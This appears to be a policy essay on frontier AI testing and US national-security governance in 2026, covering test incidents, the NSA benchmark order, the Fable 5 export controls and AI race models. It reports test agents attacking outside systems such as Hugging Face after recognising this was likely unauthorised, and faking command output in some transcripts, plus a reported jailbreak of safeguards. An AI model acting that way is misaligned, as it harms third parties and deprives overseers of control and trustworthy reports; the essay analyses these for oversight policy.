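Gain-of-function research in virology gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Scientists disagree mainly about work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams said they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. American biosecurity advisers first asked journals to leave out important details but later accepted revised papers, which were published in 2012. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017.

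The ferret experiments created viruses that had not existed before. An ordinary test of a finished AI model leaves the model unchanged, so cancelling the test would only keep people from learning what the model can do. But some tests do create a new, more dangerous model, such as when a tester retrains a model on hacking data to find its limits. The purpose-built harmful models that Zelikow and colleagues proposed are much closer to the ferret experiments than to an ordinary capability test.

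A virus that escapes from a laboratory can copy itself, and nobody can switch it off. In the 2026 incidents, the agents' actions reached the outside world, but the models stayed on their developers' or testers' computers. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself elsewhere, and UK AISI could end its incident by shutting down the machines. However, stolen passwords and malicious packages can still do harm after a shutdown. The comparison with a virus would be much closer if an agent copied its own weights to computers its developer didn't control.

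Another difference is that the bird flu papers gave other scientists information about how to make the virus more transmissible, while a model's test score doesn't show anyone how to build the model. An attack transcript can come closer to instructions for carrying out the attack.

Testing an existing model can still create a danger that the public would not otherwise face. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and it tested the model without the safeguards on its public products. As with a laboratory leak, the people at risk had not agreed to take part. This is a good reason to require strong containment for all such tests. Training a model to be more dangerous should also require separate approval, based on a specific benefit that testing existing models could not provide.

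### The October practices

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, an NSA centre and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The inclusion of implicit limits matters for UK AISI's test because the institute had never written down the rule against approaching real people.

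Several of the practices would have addressed that summer's failures. Operators should tell agents exactly which systems are in scope, allow network access only to an approved list where possible, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents, but they might have helped less at OpenAI, where some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on.

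For the later stages, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says testers should keep agents away from their own logs, shut down affected runs automatically and, before restarting, check that new controls would have caught the earlier incident. The advice about logs responds to real behaviour, since Greenblatt reported that agents had faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, though all the fakes that METR and Redwood saw were easily spotted tests.

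The ten practices deal almost entirely with agents that act outside their limits. Under them, companies should assess the risks before a training run, and start or resume it only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident during training, companies should avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making future misbehaviour harder to detect. A risk assessment might stop a company from turning a dangerous-capability test into a training task, but none of the practices deals with that directly. The practices also encourage companies to tell victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public about incidents, but they don't cover which capability results a tester should withhold.

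TechRadar fairly complains that the document is written for AI developers and testers, although most of the victims were neither. The document does, however, tell developers to contact the people affected. The greater weakness may be that companies can ignore it. According to the same article, OpenAI took 84 days after the breach to notify Australia. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, which would leave out many other cases. NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says a separate part may cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

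### Pausing the tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. In August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records stronger security protocols and organisational changes. UK AISI stopped all related tests and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI began shutting down its ExploitGym runs on 19 July and now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

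A pause in testing prevents test agents from attacking anyone and gives testers time to repair their environments. It does not stop a developer from reusing old test tasks for training, and it does not affect results that are already public. Anthropic also uses these evaluations to decide which safeguards a new model needs. If the company kept releasing models during the pause, it would know less about each one, and without outside testers, nobody independent could check its judgement. A pause therefore makes most sense when releases wait as well, or when testers can move quickly to a full simulation like the one UK AISI used for Astra.

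## What changes when security agencies control testing

Companies and a British civilian institute ran the tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. By then, the American government had given a spy agency the lead role in deciding which models counted as dangerous.

In May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, still seemed likely to keep that job. It signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that it had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Washington Post reported the same month that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), the White House's plans suggested it preferred the intelligence agencies. President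 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

### The text of the order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work, and the Commerce Department takes part through NIST, one of several offices they must consult.

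The NSA's director makes the final determination but should first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. Nobody from NIST is on that list, so the department that has a testing centre has no guaranteed say. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), assumes that the NSA does both.

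The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The next stage is voluntary for developers. Those that take part can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it and help select the trusted partners who will get it early. The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". People often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the correct wording in its summary but later refers to a review "before public release".

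The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose a company plans to give a model to some banks and hospitals on 1 March and release it to everyone on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January, two months before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would first get the model on 2 March, a day after the banks and hospitals.

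The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury leads with help from the NSA and CISA. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. It is meant to keep teams from scanning the same code, check the flaws they find, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. Companies join voluntarily. The clearinghouse could ease the shortage of people to check and repair flaws, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

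Section 3, which contains the benchmark and the 30-day access, ends with a clause that bars reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld, in *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, that voluntary review is the "legal ceiling" on what the executive branch can do without Congress.

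Koopman objected that only half of the arrangement is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, but it can't refuse the label, and it can't see or contest the benchmark used to assign it. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order attaches no penalty to the label, so his complaint would matter most if officials later used the label to justify stronger measures.

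### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American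 export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government based the directive on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

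Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that before the launch, American officials, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

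Anthropic shut both models down for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a clear and fair process set out in law. It argued that no frontier company could release anything new if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind.

Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the warning to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic had repeated the work with weaker models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

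Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right check, because it measures what Fable 5 added to the tools attackers already had. But Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, which it badly wanted back. A narrow weakness can be the first sign of a wider one, so officials who had just learned of this one had some reason to act before they fully understood it. Outsiders have had little to judge by except Anthropic's description.

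### How the models came back

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the model's licence requirement. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if officials had more confidence in a short list of known users than in safeguards meant to stop unknown ones.

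The licence requirement also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It also said that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see why both models had to be withdrawn.

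The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the decision followed security commitments from the company. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside them, computing power for their research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. The company said some of these commitments continued existing work and others were new.

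### A licence requirement ten days after the order

The directive does not contradict the text of the order. The order's licensing provision governs only how section 3 is interpreted. It doesn't forbid licensing under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used export law, so it didn't need authority from the order. Anthropic could not have sued under the order, because under section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

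It is less clear that export law extends that far. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and that advice was still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power.

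The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement. Since the department withdrew the controls within three weeks, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

In practice, the directive did what section 3 says it does not authorise. For eighteen days, Anthropic needed a licence to offer its best public model to foreigners, and could not offer it to Americans without a way to tell them from foreigners. The episode also made "voluntary" requests harder to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Its executives said the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, an article on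 the University of Georgia's site. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with concerns about the administration's actions, according to The National (2026). When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had not given OpenAI a "green light", because the company needed no permission. That describes the order correctly, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so it had good reason not to treat the government's request as optional.

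### The framework in August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. A White House official said talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House also told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models.

That exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them, so a test could prevent the release only in the weeks before publication. After that, the NSA can download the model, but so can criminals. The decision fits better with trade policy. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

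In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't name any participating companies, and Defense One found nothing in his remarks to show that developers had begun handing over unreleased models. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks.

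Kosiba wanted much more than testing. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had told the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

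The agency that judges whether a model is dangerous also wants to use dangerous models in its own work. Under the order, labeling a model "covered" can lead to up to 30 days of early access. The order states that this access should come with limits on use, but it doesn't specify them. While testing a model, an NSA team could easily learn how it might help with the agency's own spying.

### What the public no longer sees

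The order made the NSA's cyber benchmark secret, but it did not require CAISI to stop publishing its own work. The White House imposed that requirement separately, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded two weeks later in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, but he also asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible.

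Budd's best example concerned competition with China. CAISI had published evaluations, most recently on 1 May, that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and described the DeepSeek models' security weaknesses. An American business could read these before deciding whether to build on a cheap Chinese model. Secrecy kept this information from the companies that the administration wanted to win the competition.

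By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had still not resumed publication. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had a small budget and that its staff answered informally to the White House. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was serving as its acting director. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

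Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, told the Associated Press that the centre's purpose had become unclear because the government was also encouraging the largest companies to hire their own evaluators. A company can limit what an evaluator sees or end the arrangement. The centre might be a useful check on these private tests, but the public can't know while its findings stay secret.

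Some work with the centre's name on it still appears. NIST's guidance on incidents came out in October. That autumn Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the benchmark's 600 questions about chemistry with both good and bad uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could yield either a useful material or a harmful one. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

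Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often identified that a question could have a dangerous use but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as a question's risk rose and its benefit fell, but found no such pattern. These findings are useful for assessing safeguards, but less so for assessing how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

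DualChem also shows a sensible way to divide what is public from what is secret. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but publishes the overall results. The public can't see the questions, threshold or scores of the NSA's benchmark. Keeping the scores secret may protect something other than the test, such as a weakness that spies are using or an official's embarrassing mistake, and outsiders can't tell which.

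### Britain loses its place in the queue and gets it back

As American results disappeared, the public relied more on UK AISI, which kept publishing. But the institute can test an American model before release only if the developer gives it access, and in September that access came into doubt.

The first sign was a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that no organisation outside the United States had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. De Zoete stressed that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

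Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models.

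The request applied the order's sequence to an ally, putting the US government first and other trusted partners after it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a new model may find flaws in American networks, and every extra organisation that holds the model early is another place it could leak from. But British hospitals and banks often run the same software. If the US government found a flaw and kept it secret for a month, Britain, its closest intelligence partner, would stay exposed.

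The United States would also lose out if UK AISI could test models only after release. The institute is far better funded than CAISSI, and its tests on simulated networks showed how far the Astra models had advanced. A developer can still fix a problem the institute finds after release, but customers will already be using the model.

The administration reversed its decision within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, announced it the next day. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before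 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

His caution was justified, because the September request and the reversal were both informal, and neither government would need to change a law to end the access again. The institute's results on GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, show that it did test at least one of OpenAI's newer models.

### What the NSA adds and what it costs

The strongest reason to involve the NSA is that it knows which attacks matter. Its staff know how foreign spies break into networks and which defences usually stop them, so they can design tests that resemble a real operation. A civilian tester might give equal weight to two hacking skills even if hostile governments already have one of them and lack the other. The NSA can also compare a model's work with methods that no public benchmark could include.

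Its secure facilities are a smaller advantage, because CAISI's agreements with developers already allowed tests in classified settings. Moving everything onto government computers also creates a new danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that a collection of sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for attackers.

The NSA is also likely to have influence with officials. CAISI seems to have had little effect on the decision to block Mythos and Fable, and advice from the NSA might have carried more weight, whether for or against blocking them. But the order gives the NSA no power to stop a release. In 2026, only the Commerce Department, a civilian department, forced a frontier model off the market, and it used a security law to do so. Keeping the NSA out of testing would not have prevented that.

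Despite these gains, no one outside the agency can check the benchmark. The choice of harness moved GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. If the NSA had a similar test with a secret threshold of 80%, its choice of harness alone would decide whether the model was covered, and the developer could not point out a poor choice. A weak harness is the worse error for national security, since it could let a dangerous model pass as harmless.

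The agency also has little reason to look for such errors. It helped design the test, its director applies the standard, and nobody outside sees the result. Civilian testers make mistakes too, including those that led to the summer's break-ins. But METR and Redwood could read transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and other testers learned from what they found. Only people with clearances and access to the programme can correct a classified test.

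### Assessors from outside the agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors while keeping the benchmark classified. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as the assessors. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

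The centres already have secure buildings and people with clearances. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would gain nothing from a particular result. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for government use after an outside assessment. Liu accepts that an extra step would take time and money, but expects the existing contracts to keep the cost manageable.

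Her plan would make technical errors easier to catch. It would do less about the NSA's other interests, because the centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that needs the department's next contract might hesitate to tell the agency that its test is poor. The public would still see nothing. Adding an assessor from CAISSI or a cleared team from UK AISI would bring in people with a different employer. Publishing a yearly count of disagreements would give the public some information without revealing secrets about any model.

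Liu's second proposal deals with access. The order lets the government help choose trusted partners but gives no criteria for them, so a rejected company can't tell what it lacks. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital group might qualify, for example, because it runs an essential service and has staff who can act on the flaws a model finds. Publishing criteria would be much cheaper than independent assessment and would make it harder for officials to reward friends of the administration.

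Neither change would have helped Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department acted under export law, not the order. A similar safeguard could apply to export law. The department could still act at once in an emergency, but an independent tester would have a few days to check whether weaker models could do the same thing. If they could, the controls would lapse.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

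By the autumn the White House was relying on the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, and by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press story on CAISSI.

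OpenAI has since taken a step towards outside scrutiny. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197*, in early December, that OpenAI had announced "at least some form of embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. They could see far more than a tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks, but the company still decides whom to admit. He also noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a five-part proposal for AI legislation.

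On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his intelligence director. The announcement followed his meeting with the heads of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. That is a much wider group than the officials who choose the NSA's threshold. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice still saw Clayton's appointment as part of a push to leave model safety to executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

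The Force's early statements left its authority unclear. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including when to report them. A developer that did not want to report an incident could reasonably ask whether it had to.

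Other departments organised themselves around the Force. The Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its AI investigations and serve as the main contact for Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its tasks include advising on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI and on judging whether companies' compliance measures are adequate. That could eventually give testing standards some legal weight, for instance if prosecutors asked whether a company had followed them. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's programmes continued unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

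By early December the division of labour between the Force, the NSA and CAISSI was still unsettled. The Force has 120 days to recommend a federal response. Even if that period began with Trump's announcement, it runs until February 2027.

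## Whether the national security framing speeds up the race

When President Trump put his intelligence director at the head of the Super Intelligence Force, officials in Beijing could only guess whether the appointment was meant to protect American networks or to help American spies break into Chinese ones. International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma. A state acts to make itself safer, a rival can't be sure the action is defensive, and the rival responds with measures of its own. Both may end up less safe, even if neither meant to attack.

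The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Frontier models meet the second condition almost perfectly, because defenders who want to repair software flaws and spies who want to exploit them search for flaws in the same way. The NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos for both purposes. The first condition is harder to judge, because defenders got access to Mythos first, but most of the flaws it found in open-source software still have no patch.

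Trade restrictions can feed the dilemma too. If Washington blocks sales of advanced chips to China to keep them from the Chinese army, Beijing may see this as an attempt to hold back its whole economy and pay Chinese companies to make their own. American officials may then cite that spending as proof that China is racing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wanted to avoid part of this reaction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports his view that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own chips.

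The dilemma would exist whatever words officials used. But critics of the national security framing think that describing AI as a contest between states makes each government more afraid of a rival's success, and so more willing to take risks to prevent it. In 2013, three researchers at Oxford modelled the second step, from fear to risk-taking, mathematically.

### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner at 0.7 has a 70% chance of a working AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

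Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. At 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to the team as its own. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.5. The follower then has almost a 50% chance of success, worth nearly 0.5. Letting the leader win gives the follower an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is worth only 0.4. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond.

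The leader can stop cutting safety at 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would now have to drop to 0.3. That is worth 0.3 to the follower, the same as letting the leader win, so the follower gains nothing by racing. In general, the follower stops when the leader's safety minus the lead equals the leader's safety times (1 − enmity). The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

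| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, even though neither team's ability to build AI changes. Security language could raise the risk in this way if it persuades officials that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same reasoning, in which officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

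The rule partly supports the security approach, because a longer lead makes the leader safer, and export controls and better protection against theft might lengthen it. But safety improves only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If a policy raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If enmity rose only to 0.8, safety would improve slightly.

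A similar trade-off applies to a government project that merges rival companies. Having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, because the leader is then likely to be further ahead of the next team. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and known to everyone, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face about a 67% chance of disaster. Merging them into two national teams would lower that chance if enmity stayed the same, but would leave it at about 67% if enmity rose to 1.

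These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or a lead on these scales. How high enmity ought to be is also open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, a government that treats defeat as the end of its independence is taking risks to prevent something that probably wouldn't happen.

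### How information can raise the danger

Capability tests show who is ahead, and by how much. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
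|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When the highest possible capability is larger, skill matters more compared with cutting corners, so dropping precautions is less likely to change who wins.

In the top row, both teams know nothing about anyone's capability and choose a safety level of 0.5. A small cut in safety would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, because its rival could be anywhere in the range. Once everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which is below 0.5 three times out of four. A close race is especially dangerous because even a small cut in safety can decide it.

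It does not follow that governments should classify their tests. Each frontier developer tests its own models before anyone else sees them, so none is in the position of the teams that don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers still don't know how hard superintelligence would be to build, but they know a great deal about their current models.

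The realistic choice is therefore between the last two columns, and neither is always better. With a highest capability of 1 and moderate enmity, openness reduces the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. With a highest capability of 2, secrecy is safer. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

These results depend on several assumptions. The race has one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. Caution always slows a team down, though in reality a company may lose customers if its product is unreliable. The teams can't negotiate or respond to a result by spending more money. They also know exactly how much danger remains at each level of precaution, so they can never learn from a test that AI is more dangerous than they thought.

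Real tests often produce information that makes developers more careful, which the race model leaves out. For example, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records. A government worried about races could publish what it learns about agents escaping their limits while revealing less about exactly how far ahead its best company is.

### The effects of race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual race. They worried that both could make conflict more likely or encourage people to neglect safety and governance. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. They also looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation.

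*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, adds that people who believe in a race come to see ethical considerations as impediments and remove them from research. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge essay collection think the accuracy of the arms race framing matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling. Both are plausible accounts of how language could influence policy, but neither measures how much it has.

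There is better evidence that companies use talk of a race with China to get what they want. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, while they questioned him about Facebook's misuse of personal data. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright rules.

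It is harder to show that this lobbying changed decisions. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The campaign's warning about China may still have influenced him, but he might have vetoed the bill without it.

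### Giving up regulation for security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how talk of an AI race leads to what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a state must remove safety rules to win the race and so protect itself. If each state does this because it expects its rivals to, all of them become less safe. Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems, and asks whether deregulation would solve them.

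The Regulation Sacrifice depends on three promises. The first is that extra speed will produce a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Performance scores can understate a lead, as Kimi K3's weak cyber results relative to American models suggest. Still, most estimates put the American lead at a matter of months. Permanently giving up a safety rule to gain a few months isn't worth it unless those months are decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja think they could be if AI begins to improve itself.

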